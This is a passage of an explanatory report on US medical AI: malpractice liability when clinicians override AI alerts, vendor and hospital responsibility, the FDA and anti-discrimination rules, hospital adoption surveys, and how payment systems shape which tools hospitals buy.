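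An insurer that shares a budget with its doctors has less need to review their requests for approval. Kaiser's Medicare Advantage plans received 0.6 requests per member in 2024, the fewest of any large insurer in KFF's comparison. Kaiser's doctors have less reason to order a profitable but useless treatment, but they may also fail to offer a useful one. If they do, there is no denial for the patient to appeal or for KFF to count.

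In May 2026, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that CMS should have submitted WISeR to Congress before starting it (*Applicability of the Congressional Review Act*, 2026). A House committee approved a ban on funding the pilot in June, but the bill stalled. In July, the Senate voted 50–46 against taking up a repeal. Hanson notes that the temporary spending law that keeps WISeR running expires on December 11, 2026, which gives opponents another chance to stop it.

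## Legal liability when a clinician overrides the software

Doctors can ignore most of the alerts described so far, but a doctor who ignores a correct one may have to defend that choice in court. In a randomized experiment with more than 1,300 members of the public, about 73% sided with a patient whose radiologist had missed a brain bleed that AI had found, compared with 56% when the radiologist had worked without AI. Participants who learned how often the software made mistakes were more lenient.

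US courts have decided few cases about medical AI, so nobody knows how well these percentages predict real verdicts. Most of those cases concern faulty software or doctors who relied on a wrong result, rather than doctors who overrode a correct one. Even so, fear of a lawsuit can push doctors to act on weak alerts, and it gives hospitals a reason to be wary of software that records every warning.

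### What the patient has to prove

A patient who sues for malpractice has to prove that the doctor owed them a duty of care, that the doctor breached it, that the patient was harmed, and that the breach caused the harm. The duty is rarely in doubt once treatment has begun. A doctor breaches it by falling below the standard of care, meaning what a reasonably careful doctor would have done in the same circumstances. In US trials, each side usually hires its own medical experts, and the jury decides whose account of good practice to believe (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026, *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*).

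Suppose an emergency doctor sends home a man with nausea, and he dies of a heart attack the next day. To win a lawsuit, his family must show that a careful doctor would have tested him and that treatment would probably have saved him. If the doctor sends a healthy man for a needless catheterization and nothing goes wrong, the patient has no injury to sue over. A needless CT scan can cause a cancer, but the cancer may appear decades later, and nobody can prove that the scan caused it.

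Patients' claims fit this pattern. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* cites the radiologist Leonard Berlin's 1995 finding that most radiology lawsuits in Cook County, Illinois, alleged a missed diagnosis. *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology* cites a more recent British review in which most claims against radiologists involved a missed or delayed tumor diagnosis.

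Defensive testing means ordering tests mainly to avoid a lawsuit. In the threshold rule, legal risk raises *B*, the benefit of acting on an ill patient, and leaves *C*, the cost of acting on a healthy one, almost unchanged. Defensive testing isn't always bad for patients. In the earlier example, a party that paid $500 for each needless action but only $5,000 for each missed case acted only when the risk of disease was above 9%, although the best threshold for everyone was about 1%. Adding an expected legal cost of $20,000 per missed case lowers the party's threshold to about 2%, much closer to the best one. If the expected legal cost is $200,000, the threshold falls to 0.24% and the party over-tests.

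It is hard to measure how much testing doctors order out of fear of lawsuits, because a doctor who earns a fee from each test would have a reason to over-test even without that fear. In one survey, more than 52% of breast radiologists named lawsuits as a source of stress, according to *Radiologist burnout*. In another, many emergency doctors said they wouldn't accept even a 1 in 1,000 risk of a missed cardiac event. Neither survey measured how many tests the doctors ordered. Mullainathan and Obermeyer found that doctors left many high-risk patients untested, so fear of lawsuits doesn't reliably prevent missed disease.

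### An experiment with mock jurors

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment on how AI affects jurors' views of a missed diagnosis. Michael Bernstein, a radiology researcher at Brown, and colleagues used two invented lawsuits. In one, a radiologist missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain, and the patient suffered permanent damage. In the other, a radiologist missed lung cancer on a CT scan, and the patient died.

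The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five versions. One version didn't mention AI. In the other four, the AI had either found the abnormality or missed it too, and some of these versions also gave the AI's error rate. The table shows results for the brain bleed.

| What participants read | Sided with the patient |
|---|---:|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
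| The AI also missed the bleed, and participants learned its error rate | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | 72.9% |

In the lung cancer case, 78.7% sided with the patient when the AI had found the cancer (Bettelheim, 2026, *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*).

With about 1,300 people divided among five versions, chance could move each percentage by at least 6 points. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that radiologists are legally safer when AI makes the same mistake than when they use no AI. The 17-point increase when the AI found the bleed, which Bernstein calls the "AI penalty", is much harder to attribute to chance.

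The error rate in the third row is the false omission rate, the share of unflagged scans that show the disease. Bernstein thinks people tend to see AI as magic and become more sympathetic to radiologists once they learn that it makes mistakes. This explanation makes sense when the AI was right and the radiologist overrode it. It is less convincing when both missed the bleed, because learning that the AI is unreliable should make its agreement a weaker excuse. Participants may instead have concluded that the scan must have been unusually difficult if software that rarely misses a bleed missed this one.

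The share of flags that are false is the more useful figure for defending a doctor who overrode one. For example, a lawyer for a University of Michigan doctor who overrode the first Epic Sepsis Model could have told the jury that about seven of every eight flags there were false. A hospital that had never checked the model on its own patients would have had no such figure.

Members of the same team later tested whether reading the scan twice would protect the radiologist. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes their 2026 experiment with 282 people, which again used a brain bleed that AI had found. When the radiologist read the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it, nearly 75% of participants decided that the radiologist had failed in the duty of care. The share fell to 53% when the radiologist read it both before and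 after seeing the AI's result.

The patient suffered the same injury in both versions, so the second reading helped only the radiologist's defense. In practice, a second reading might also catch some missed bleeds, but it takes time, and saving radiologists' time is one of the main reasons to buy such software. According to AJMC (2026), the researchers don't know whether two readings would help a radiologist when the AI also misses the disease.

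### Accepting or rejecting treatment advice

An earlier experiment, reported in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), concerned treatment instead of diagnosis. In its scenario, a doctor consulted an AI system about chemotherapy for a woman with ovarian cancer. The AI recommended either the standard dose or one five times higher, and the doctor either accepted the advice or gave the other dose. The patient was harmed in every version.

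Participants rated how reasonable the doctor's decision was on a scale from 1 to 7. The first column shows ratings from 1,356 Americans in 2020. The second shows ratings from 2023, when Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,202 participants.

| AI's advice and doctor's decision | Dose given | 2020 rating | 2023 rating |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Standard dose, accepted | Standard | 5.77 | 5.45 |
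| High dose, accepted | High | 5.09 | 5.16 |
| High dose, rejected | Standard | 4.55 | 5.03 |
| Standard dose, rejected | High | 3.87 | 4.74 |

Doctors who followed standard advice got the best ratings, and those who rejected it got the worst. But in 2020, a doctor who gave the standard dose against the AI's advice still scored 1.2 points lower than one who gave it on the AI's advice. In Bernstein's experiment, too, the same care looked worse when the doctor had disagreed with the AI.

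Tobia and colleagues predicted that the legal incentive to accept AI advice would grow as the technology became more common. The repeat experiment doesn't support this so far. The gap in ratings between accepting and rejecting standard advice shrank from 1.9 points to 0.7, and people rated the two responses to high-dose advice about equally. Tacconelli and colleagues surveyed 248 German doctors, because German courts rely heavily on medical experts rather than juries. They also rated a colleague who rejected standard advice lower (5.31) than one who accepted it (6.03).

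Neither version of this experiment included a doctor who worked without AI, so the experiment can't show whether a hospital increases its doctors' legal risk by installing the software.

### What a written case leaves out

People in these experiments read a short description and gave their own opinion, whereas real jurors hear rival experts and the doctor's explanation, then have to agree with one another. A good defense expert would probably explain how often the software is wrong, so the penalty for disagreeing with it might be smaller at a real trial.

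Most malpractice claims settle before a jury decides them. The likely verdict influences what the two sides will accept, but a settlement may also depend on the cost of a trial or a hospital's wish to avoid publicity. The experiments don't show whether a stored AI warning makes patients more likely to sue, which could matter more than its effect on the jury.

Tobia and colleagues excluded about a third of the people who completed the 2020 chemotherapy survey, mostly for failing comprehension questions. A court can't remove jurors that way, but the results were similar when the researchers included everyone.

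Every scenario also begins after the patient has been harmed. A doctor's total legal risk is the chance of harming a patient multiplied by the chance of losing the resulting case. Suppose following a piece of bad advice would injure 10% of patients and overriding it would injure 2%. If juries sided with 50% of the patients injured by following it and 75% of those injured by overriding it, the doctor would lose 5 cases per 100 patients by following the advice and 1.5 by overriding it. A doctor with good reason to distrust the software is therefore often safer overriding it.

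### Four outcomes of an alert

The calculation is less favorable when a doctor or nurse can't tell which alerts are wrong. Mello's *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools* describes a hypothetical hospital whose software alerts the bedside nurse when a patient's risk of sepsis reaches 25%. The nurse can follow or override the alert, which may be right or wrong.

| Patient's condition | Nurse follows the alert | Nurse overrides the alert |
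|---|---|---|
| Sepsis (alert is right) | Early treatment; little reason to sue | Late treatment; the patient can sue and use the alert as evidence |
| No sepsis (alert is wrong) | Needless tests or antibiotics; a lawsuit is likely only after serious harm | No needless treatment; nobody sues |

If the software's probabilities are accurate, 75 of every 100 patients just above the alert threshold don't have sepsis. A nurse who overrode all 100 alerts would be right 75 times, but a jury in a lawsuit would hear about only one of the 25 patients who had sepsis. Following every alert is therefore legally safer for the nurse, while patients and insurers bear most of the cost of the false alarms. Grayson Baird, one of Bernstein's co-authors, likewise says in Penn State's article that radiologists avoid disagreeing with AI because of the consequences they could face for a mistake, and patients then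 go through the follow-up scans.

The software can also be wrong when it sends no alert, and a nurse who relies on the lack of one may still face a claim that the patient was obviously ill. *Malpractice Claims Involving AI Tools Are Emerging* describes lawsuits in which patients argued that doctors should have ignored mistaken software advice. In Bernstein's experiment, half the participants sided with the patient even when the AI had also missed the bleed, so a doctor can't count on the software's mistake to excuse their own.

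A stored alert worries hospitals because it gives the patient's lawyer a dated warning that staff didn't act on. Without it, experts for the two sides might argue about whether a careful nurse would have noticed anything. Berlin observed that once somebody points out an abnormality on an X-ray, jurors can see it and find it hard to excuse a trained radiologist for missing it. Some institutions keep AI marks permanently with the images, and a saved mark points to the abnormality in the same way.

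The worry about stored alerts can affect where a hospital sets the threshold. In the first section's example, staff acted on 60% of alerts at the lenient setting and 90% at the strict one.

| Ill patients out of 20 | Lenient setting | Strict setting |
|---|---:|---:|
| Flagged and treated | 10.8 | 12.6 |
| Flagged but ignored | 7.2 | 1.4 |
| Never flagged | 2.0 | 6.0 |

The strict setting leaves 20% fewer ill patients untreated, but it cuts the number with an ignored alert on file by about 80%. A hospital's lawyers might therefore favor the strict setting even if the lenient one caught more disease because staff responded to it so well. Deleting old alerts would remove evidence against the hospital, but also the data that could prove most of them were false.

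### When leaving out the software is the mistake

A hospital can avoid stored alerts by refusing the software, but that may not always be safer. Mello and Guha (2024) point out in *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI* that older forms of decision support have helped hospitals prevent injuries and malpractice claims. They argue that courts or patients could eventually see a refusal to adopt new tools as harmful.

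The standard of care depends partly on what other doctors do, so it can change as more doctors use a tool. Some states now judge doctors by what a reasonable doctor would do rather than by what doctors customarily do. There, a hospital might have trouble justifying not having a cheap, proven tool, even if many other hospitals lacked it too.

For most of the tools covered so far, a claim that a hospital should have used the software would be weak today. A patient would struggle to argue that a careful hospital needed the first Epic Sepsis Model. AI for mammograms has better evidence, but the main US trial is still under way. If the US results are good, a woman whose cancer a radiologist missed could have the software read her old mammogram. If it marked the tumor, she would have evidence that the clinic's decision not to use it had delayed her diagnosis. A patient whose sepsis was missed would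 find it harder to show that the lack of software caused harm, since even a correct alert helps only if staff respond.

### Clinician, hospital or vendor

Mello and Guha reviewed 803 court cases and studied 51 decisions about physical injuries involving software, inside and outside health care. The medical cases involved faulty software for managing care, clinicians' use of software to make decisions, or devices whose built-in software malfunctioned. Patients' claims often failed because they could show that the software had made an error but not which design flaw had caused it. Identifying the flaw is especially hard with AI, since even its developers may not be able to explain a particular result.

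Courts have hesitated to apply product liability law to software because it isn't a physical object. For certain devices that the FDA has reviewed, federal law blocks injury claims in state courts. These limits make doctors and hospitals easier to sue than vendors. The public also seems to blame doctors more. Johns Hopkins researchers, whom Bettelheim cites, found that people consistently considered physicians more liable than vendors, health systems or regulators.

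Software vendors can also face claims. In *Lowe v. Cerner*, a patient who had not been under continuous monitoring stopped breathing normally and suffered a permanent disability. She settled with the hospital, then sued Cerner, the maker of its patient-record software, over the design of the ordering screen. A federal trial court ruled for Cerner because the software met government standards. An appeals court reversed that decision and let her claim continue because her experts had shown that the software fell short of other standards, according to Hogan Lovells' *LS&HC Horizons 2023* (2023).

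A 2023 Alabama decision shows how a contract can protect a vendor. Joshua Sampson, 29, went to a clinic for heart tests after his father died of a congenital heart defect. The clinic sent his measurements to HeartWise, a company whose software rated his heart ultrasound normal. His mother testified that a nurse practitioner in effect told him he was healthy. Sampson died 17 days later of a congenital heart condition. One of the clinic's doctors said that nobody had interpreted the actual ultrasound images before his death.

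In *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation*, the Alabama Supreme Court rejected the family's negligence claim against HeartWise. Mello and Guha explain that HeartWise's license left final decisions to the clinic's doctors and that state law didn't count the company as a health care provider. But the court let a fraud claim against the company go forward because the family had substantial evidence that Sampson relied on its description of its program. A brochure had promised to eliminate "months of experimentation finding the right diagnosis". The court also revived the negligence claims against the clinic and its doctors, but on procedural grounds, so it didn't decide whether they should have questioned the software.

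Law firms now recommend this kind of protection to vendors. HLC's *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks* suggests that training and marketing materials describe AI as an aid to a clinician's judgment, not a replacement for it. But in an interview with Stanford Medicine, Mello and Guha advise hospitals to resist such disclaimers and to ask vendors for indemnification, a promise to pay for errors in the model. The hospital would remain responsible for installing or using the software badly.

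Suppose a patient wins $1 million from a hospital because of an error in the model. With an indemnification clause, the vendor reimburses the hospital. Without one, the hospital or its insurer bears the loss, and a disclaimer may prevent them from recovering anything from the vendor. A small vendor might be unable to pay, so Mello and Guha also suggest requiring vendors to carry a minimum level of insurance. They call AI a buyer's market in which hospitals can demand good terms. That is probably true for a hospital choosing among several mammography programs, but less so for one that uses a free model included in its EHR.

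Doctors usually have no part in these negotiations. In November 2026, the American Medical Association (AMA) called for laws to protect doctors from liability when AI harms a patient despite being used as intended (Bettelheim, 2026, *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*). The AMA wants hospitals, insurers and vendors to be responsible when they require doctors to use a particular product. The positions of hospitals and device makers would also move costs to others. Hospitals generally want vendors to monitor the software, while the device makers' trade group opposes monitoring rules that don't depend on a product's actual risk.

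The AMA's proposal has some merit, since a doctor often can't check whether the software used an outdated diagnosis or incomplete laboratory results. But doctors who couldn't be held liable for following AI would have even less reason to question it. Injured patients might also go uncompensated unless lawmakers made vendors easier to sue, so the AMA's demand that AI companies carry liability insurance would not be enough on its own.

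### The federal rule against discrimination

Hospitals also have a legal duty to check whether their tools treat some groups of patients unfairly. A 2024 rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits health programs that receive federal money from discriminating by race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability through "patient care decision support tools". The term includes paper flowcharts for triage (Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care*), so a hospital can't avoid the rule by abandoning software. It excludes tools for scheduling, billing codes and staffing, according to McDermott's *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools*.

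The rule requires hospitals to make ongoing, reasonable efforts to find tools whose inputs measure one of these characteristics, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. HHS, the federal health department, doesn't prescribe particular steps. A search for tools that use race would have missed the care-management score that overlooked sick Black patients, because race wasn't one of its inputs. The general ban on discrimination still applies to such a score, but a hospital would have to compare its results across groups to notice the problem.

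Most of the rule remains in force. In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down the parts that extended the definition of sex discrimination to include gender identity. HHS listed those parts in a June 2026 notice (Federal Register, 2026), and the section on decision support is not among them.

This duty could also affect malpractice cases. Mello and Guha note that software may work well for some patients and badly for others, which makes it hard to prove that a doctor should have distrusted a particular result. If a hospital's own review had found that a tool often missed disease in older women, for example, a doctor who overrode its low score for such a patient would have a good explanation. A hospital that never told its doctors about the review would be in a much worse position.

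### Which software the FDA reviews

Federal law exempts some decision support from regulation as a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued in January, explains how the agency interprets the exemption. To qualify, software must meet four conditions:

1. It doesn't analyze medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or continuous measurements such as a heart-rhythm trace.
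2. It works with medical information, such as facts about the patient.
3. It supports a health professional's decision instead of giving a specific diagnosis or order.
4. It explains its recommendation well enough for the professional to review the basis independently.

*A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) describes the FDA's new guidance as more permissive than the 2022 version. The FDA previously said that software giving a risk score for a specific disease was a device. It now says it will choose not to regulate some of these programs, and some that recommend a single option when only one is medically appropriate. The agency calls this enforcement discretion and can reverse it later.

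Whether software needs FDA review still depends partly on the time available for a decision. A program that estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test could avoid review, but the company would need the FDA's permission to sell it if it predicted an event in the next 24 hours. By that reasoning, sepsis alerts and Kaiser's 12-hour warning look like medical devices. Mammography AI is a device because it analyzes images. Software that checks doctors' orders for scans against published guidelines appears to qualify for the exemption, while chatbots that advise patients directly don't, because their users aren't health professionals.

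The exemption gives vendors another reason to leave responsibility with clinicians. A company that says doctors can independently review its recommendations may avoid FDA regulation, and can use the same statement in court to argue that the doctor made the final decision. But a nurse with eight patients may not have time to review the basis of an alert.

Gonzalez and Newberger, who advise companies on FDA law, support some loosening of the rules but warn that risk scores may endanger patients if they aren't properly validated. With less FDA review, hospitals have to do more of that validation themselves. The January guidance was still in effect in the fall of 2026, and in November the FDA was considering whether AI-enabled devices need a new regulatory framework.

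## Which tools hospitals buy, and how they are paid for

Many people argue that hospitals will resist any medical AI that cuts their revenue. Axios' *How AI will — and won't — change health care*, for example, predicts resistance from providers who would perform fewer procedures. About four in five US hospitals used some kind of AI in 2025, but the national surveys behind that figure can't show whether the argument is right because they don't separate tools that reduce testing from tools that increase it.

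Payment rules favor tools that add a service. Medicare pays about $1,000 when a doctor uses AI to measure plaque in the heart's arteries, but has no comparable fee for software that leads a doctor to skip a test. Still, whether a hospital belongs to a hospital system or buys its records software from Epic predicts its use of AI much better than how insurers pay it.

### What hospitals reported in 2025

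*Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 81% of hospitals used AI and 77% used generative AI, which produces text or other content. The estimates come from 2,203 hospitals' answers to the American Hospital Association's 2025 technology survey, weighted to represent all nonfederal acute care hospitals.

Predictive AI, which includes most of the tools covered so far, was less common. The share of hospitals using it is given as 66% in the paper's text but 69% in its main table and conclusion. The higher figure is probably correct, because an appendix table gives 66% as the share that used both kinds.

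The table shows some of the uses hospitals reported. The survey didn't cover financial effects, so the last column is inferred from the payment rules.

| Use of AI | Share of hospitals | Likely effect on the hospital's finances |
|---|---:|---|
| Writing notes from recorded visits | 73% | Saves doctors' time; may allow more visits or higher bills |
| Predicting inpatients' risks, such as sepsis | 70% | Usually no extra payment; may shorten stays |
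| Finding high-risk outpatients for follow-up | 59% | Fewer paid readmissions, but lower penalties |
| Helping to read medical images | 55% | More or fewer follow-up tests, depending on the tool |
| Automating billing | 53% | Lower office costs or better collection |
| Scheduling | 53% | Fewer empty appointments |
| Suggesting billing codes | 45% | Often higher payments |
| Writing prior authorization requests | 30% | Less paperwork; perhaps fewer denials |

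Most hospitals have adopted some tools that bring in no fee. Jain, Cheatham and colleagues (2024), in *Why AI Is Good for Our Health but May Hurt Our Wallets*, explain that hospitals justify the cost of note-writing software indirectly, on the grounds that it may reduce burnout, improve billing documentation or give doctors time to see more patients.

Revenue alone doesn't explain the follow-up tools as easily. A hospital that prevents a readmission gives up perhaps $17,000 in payment, yet 59% of hospitals use AI to identify patients who need follow-up. Medicare's readmission penalties may be the reason. If so, hospitals are still responding to money, but the penalties have changed which tools are financially worthwhile.

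The survey listed 16 uses, none of which was avoiding unnecessary tests. A hospital with a program like Mullainathan and Obermeyer's would probably have ticked "clinical decision support", as would a hospital whose tools recommend more testing. 54% of hospitals ticked that option. The survey also didn't distinguish sepsis alerts that nurses act on from those they ignore. Some answers were inconsistent, since 1,622 hospitals said they used AI to predict inpatients' risks but only 1,605 said they used predictive AI. 45% of the acute care hospitals didn't respond, so the national figures could be too high if hospitals without AI were less likely to answer.

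### Why the yearly figures don't form a trend

In the 2024 survey, 71% of hospitals reported using predictive AI integrated with their EHR. The 2025 figure is 57%, but hospitals are unlikely to have removed that much software in a year. The two figures are not directly comparable because the 2025 survey worded its questions differently and asked separately about AI outside the EHR, and because the 2024 figure excluded hospitals that answered "don't know".

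*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) found that 31.5% of hospitals used generative AI in 2024. The 2024 question covered only software integrated with the EHR, so comparing that figure with the 77% for 2025 exaggerates the growth. The closest 2025 figure is 61%, which still suggests very fast adoption.

Among hospitals that used predictive AI, the share using it for billing rose from 36% in the 2023 survey to 61% in the 2024 survey, and the share using it for scheduling rose from 51% to 67%. The share using it to recommend treatments rose only from 43% to 45%.

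The fast growth in billing software could easily overstate how much hospitals prefer tools that bring in money. About 92% of these hospitals already used AI to predict inpatients' risks in 2023, so that use had little room to grow. Part of the increase in billing also came from hospital systems that introduced the software at many hospitals at once. The survey counts these as many decisions, but there may have been only a few.

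### Which hospitals adopt AI

Richwine and colleagues estimated how much each characteristic of a hospital changed its chance of using AI, holding the others constant. The table gives the differences in percentage points.

| Characteristic | Predictive AI | Generative AI |
|---|---:|---:|
| Belongs to a hospital system | +24 | +16 |
| Uses Epic's EHR | +21 | +20 |
| Has 400 or more beds, compared with under 100 | +14 | +9 |
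| Has an operating margin in the top fifth | +13 | +11 |
| Takes part in value-based payment | +6 | +5 |
| Is a critical access hospital | −8 | −3 (not significant) |

Value-based payment ties some of a hospital's income to quality or total spending instead of the number of services. Hospitals with value-based payment adopt more AI, as we would expect if hospitals avoided it mainly to protect their fees. But the difference is only about a quarter as large as the difference between hospitals that belong to a hospital system and those that don't.

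This is a weak test of the revenue argument. A hospital counted as value-based if it had any one of several arrangements, including a bonus for meeting quality targets. Such a hospital may still earn nearly all its income from fees, so the effect of full capitation could be much larger than 6 points. But hospitals that join these programs may also be better managed or more interested in new technology, which would make the effect of payment look larger than it is.

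In the 2024 survey, 81% of hospitals with four value-based arrangements used generative AI or planned to within a year, compared with 47% of those with none, a gap of 34 points. After adjusting for other hospital characteristics, Everson and colleagues found a difference of 2.6 points per arrangement, or about 10 points for four. Much of the raw gap therefore reflects the kinds of hospitals that join these arrangements. Even the remaining 10 points are weak evidence about whether value-based hospitals are more willing to cut testing, because generative AI mostly writes notes and messages.

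### How many hospitals check their tools

In the 2024 survey, 82% of hospitals with predictive AI said they had evaluated at least some of it for accuracy, and 74% said the same for bias. Far fewer did this consistently. Everson and colleagues counted hospitals that had evaluated most or all of their predictive tools on their own patients' data.

| Check on most or all predictive tools | Share of hospitals using predictive AI |
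|---|---:|
| Accuracy | 66% |
| Bias | 53% |
| Monitoring after installation | 53% |
| All three | 47% |
| None of the three | 33% |

The 33% includes hospitals that checked a few of their tools and others that checked none. Even so, a third of these hospitals could be running many alerts without knowing their local false alarm rate.

The survey also didn't measure how good the checks were. For example, comparing the care-management score with patients' bills would not have revealed its racial bias, and a local test of a sepsis model's accuracy doesn't show whether nurses respond to its alerts.

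More careful hospitals may be slower to adopt new tools. Among hospitals that were using generative AI or planned to within a year, those that did all three checks were 12 percentage points less likely to be using it already than those that did only one. Hospitals that did none were also less likely to be using it already, so the survey doesn't show that checking by itself slows adoption. But some hospitals may put off buying a tool because they want better evidence.

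### A thousand dollars for measuring plaque

Doctors can use a CT scan with injected dye to look for narrowing in the arteries that supply the heart. AI can then measure the amount and type of plaque (fatty deposits) in the artery walls. Since January 2026, Medicare has paid a national rate of just over $1,000 for this analysis (Palmer, *Who will pay for AI in health care*, 2026). That rate applies in doctors' offices and imaging centers (AuntMinnie, *CMS finalizes Medicare reimbursement for Caristo's coronary plaque analysis*). Hospital outpatient departments receive $950.50 (ACC, *Highlights From the 2026 Hospital OPPS Final Rule*, 2025).

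If the vendor charges a hospital $700 per analysis, the hospital keeps about $250 each time, or $250,000 a year for 1,000 patients. It earns this whether or not the result changes anyone's treatment. A patient with traditional Medicare would owe about $190 at the usual 20% coinsurance.

Cardiovascular Business' *Reimbursement expected to drive implementation of CCTA, coronary plaque analysis* reports that the new billing code is widely expected to speed adoption. Medicare's fee for mammogram software sped the adoption of that software, although it did not help. Palmer also describes a product that can prompt doctors to consider the scan and the AI analysis for patients who may qualify. Unlike the software at Aurora, which questioned orders for expensive scans, this product encourages them, and the hospital can bill for the result.

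Few AI tools have such a fee. By the start of 2026, only three AI devices had permanent billing codes. Jain and colleagues cite an earlier study that found only two devices, one for coronary artery disease and one for diabetic eye disease, had more than 10,000 paid claims over four years.

Medicare also has trouble setting a fair price for software. It normally bases rates on the resources a service uses, such as staff time and equipment, but software costs a lot to develop and very little to run for one more patient. In July 2026, CMS proposed grouping 36 billing codes as "Software as a Medical Service" and keeping their rates roughly stable while it developed a better method (Auble (2026), in *CMS proposes an interim payment policy for software as a medical service*). CMS issued the final 2027 outpatient rule in early November (Muoio (2026), in *CMS’ final 2027 outpatient pay rule brings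 hospitals little relief on 340B*), and its terms for software may differ from the proposal.

For hospital inpatients, Medicare can temporarily add to its fixed payment when a new technology is expensive. Amol Navathe, a former vice chair of MedPAC, points out in an interview with Penn LDI, a health policy institute, that a product must add substantial costs to qualify, which may encourage developers to set high prices. Starting with applications for fiscal year 2028, CMS will require every product seeking the extra payment to show substantial clinical improvement, according to ACR, the radiologists' society.

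### Payment for a test that nobody performs

Suppose a program advises doctors to skip a heart test for which insurers pay $3,000. The test uses $1,200 of supplies and staff time that the hospital could save or use elsewhere. Each time a doctor follows the advice, the hospital loses $1,800 if the insurer pays per test, but saves $1,200 if it receives a fixed sum whether or not the test is done.

Let *s* be the share of skipped tests that a fixed sum would have covered. The hospital's average gain per skipped test is

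$1,200 × *s* − $1,800 × (1 − *s*) = $3,000 × *s* − $1,800.

The hospital breaks even when *s* is 60%. If the software and the staff to run it cost another $300 per skipped test, the break-even *s* rises to 70%. Payments for the care of a whole population or condition make up less than 15% of the US total. When *s* is 15%, the hospital loses $1,350 per skipped test even if the software is free. Fixed payments for inpatient stays would raise *s*, but they wouldn't help with patients who go home from the emergency department.

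In principle, the insurer could share its savings by paying the hospital $2,000 for each skipped test, which would leave the hospital $200 better off and the insurer $1,000 better off. But the insurer can't tell which tests a doctor would have ordered without the software, so a hospital could claim the $2,000 for patients nobody meant to test.

The insurer could instead pay for each use of the software. If 100 risk scores led doctors to skip five tests, an insurer paying $100 per score would spend $10,000 and save $15,000 on tests. The hospital would gain $10,000 in fees and lose $9,000 in income from the skipped tests. But it would earn more if its doctors ignored the scores, because it would keep both the fees and the income from testing. Plaque analysis is much easier to pay for because the insurer is paying for a service that was performed.

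Researchers at Duke University's health system make a similar point about real tools in a comment published with *The Potential Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Health Care Spending*, by Sahni, Stein and colleagues. They used AI to identify patients at high risk of complications after surgery, so that doctors could check whether an operation fitted the patient's goals. They note that such tools can lose money under fee-for-service, because some patients have fewer procedures, and make money under value-based payment. They say the same of tools that identify patients at risk of sepsis or HIV.

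Even so, Duke built and installed more than 15 AI tools, including these. A possible loss of revenue therefore doesn't always prevent adoption, at least at a large academic center that also gains research and prestige from building such tools.

Sahni and colleagues estimate that wider use of AI could save 5% to 10% of US health spending, or $200 billion to $360 billion a year, without reducing quality. Three of the four authors are consultants, and they acknowledge that they often rely on experience with organizations rather than on trials. In a comment on their chapter, the economist David Chan objects that US health systems have not usually increased their profits by cutting costs. If hospitals and doctors decide how to use AI, they may use it for their own benefit, and the savings may never appear.

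### Why capitation may not be enough

Neither fee-for-service nor capitation rewards the right AI, according to *Payment for Clinical AI* (2026), a report by the Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI). PHTI based it on a May 2026 workshop with leaders from health systems, insurers, technology companies, investment firms, universities and federal agencies. The main example was the treatment of high blood pressure, but PHTI argues that the payment problems apply to clinical AI in general.

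Under fee-for-service, PHTI expects AI to raise total spending even if it makes each service cheaper to provide. Suppose a doctor sees 20 patients a day at $100 each, and software saves enough time to see 25. Insurers would then pay $2,500 a day instead of $2,000. The extra spending may be worthwhile if the additional patients needed care, but insurers don't save money from the doctor's time savings unless they lower the price of a visit.

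The problem grows if software can treat patients with little help from a doctor. Doctors can only see so many patients in a day, which limits how many visits an insurer has to pay for. Software that adjusts blood pressure drugs continuously has no such limit, so paying a fee for each adjustment could become very expensive.

Capitation removes the reason to add services, but PHTI argues that it still gives hospitals too little reason to adopt AI. A hospital has to pay for software, training and new ways of working before it sees any savings, and others may receive part of those savings. It also deals with many insurers, and only a minority of its patients are covered by a fixed sum. Redesigning care for those patients alone is impractical, but redesigning it for everyone reduces fee income from the rest, as in the heart test example. Even when spending falls, the hospital may not be able to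 tell which tool reduced it.

PHTI's main evidence on adoption is a national survey of 276 organizations with contracts as accountable care organizations (ACOs), groups of doctors and hospitals that can share in savings if they keep their patients' total costs down. Only a third had adopted digital technology for a common chronic condition. The study PHTI cites was about treating opioid addiction, which is very different from predicting risk in hospitals. PHTI also gives no matching figure for organizations paid only by fees, so the survey doesn't show that capitation rewards adoption too little. Many ACOs still receive fees for each service and settle up afterward, so their incentives are weaker than under a true fixed sum.

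Kaiser is a counterexample because it paid for most of its early-warning program itself, including the nurses. Capitation seems to work better when the hospital and the insurer share a budget and the organization is large enough to spread the cost. Few US hospitals meet both conditions.

### Revenue, cost, evidence or vendor

Of the possible explanations for why some hospitals lack AI, the cost of buying and staffing it best fits the survey results. Hospital systems can spread the cost of software and analysts over many sites, and hospitals with high margins can more easily afford both. Small rural hospitals are less likely to have predictive AI, which usually needs detailed patient data and somebody to respond to alerts. They are not significantly less likely to have generative AI, which a hospital can often run without closely connecting it to its EHR.

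Jain and colleagues estimate that the US spends about $46 billion a year on health information technology. Much of this goes to existing systems, hardware and salaries, which they argue leaves little for new AI products. One of the paper's lead authors works for a venture capital firm that could benefit if hospitals spent more on AI, but the survey results support the general point.

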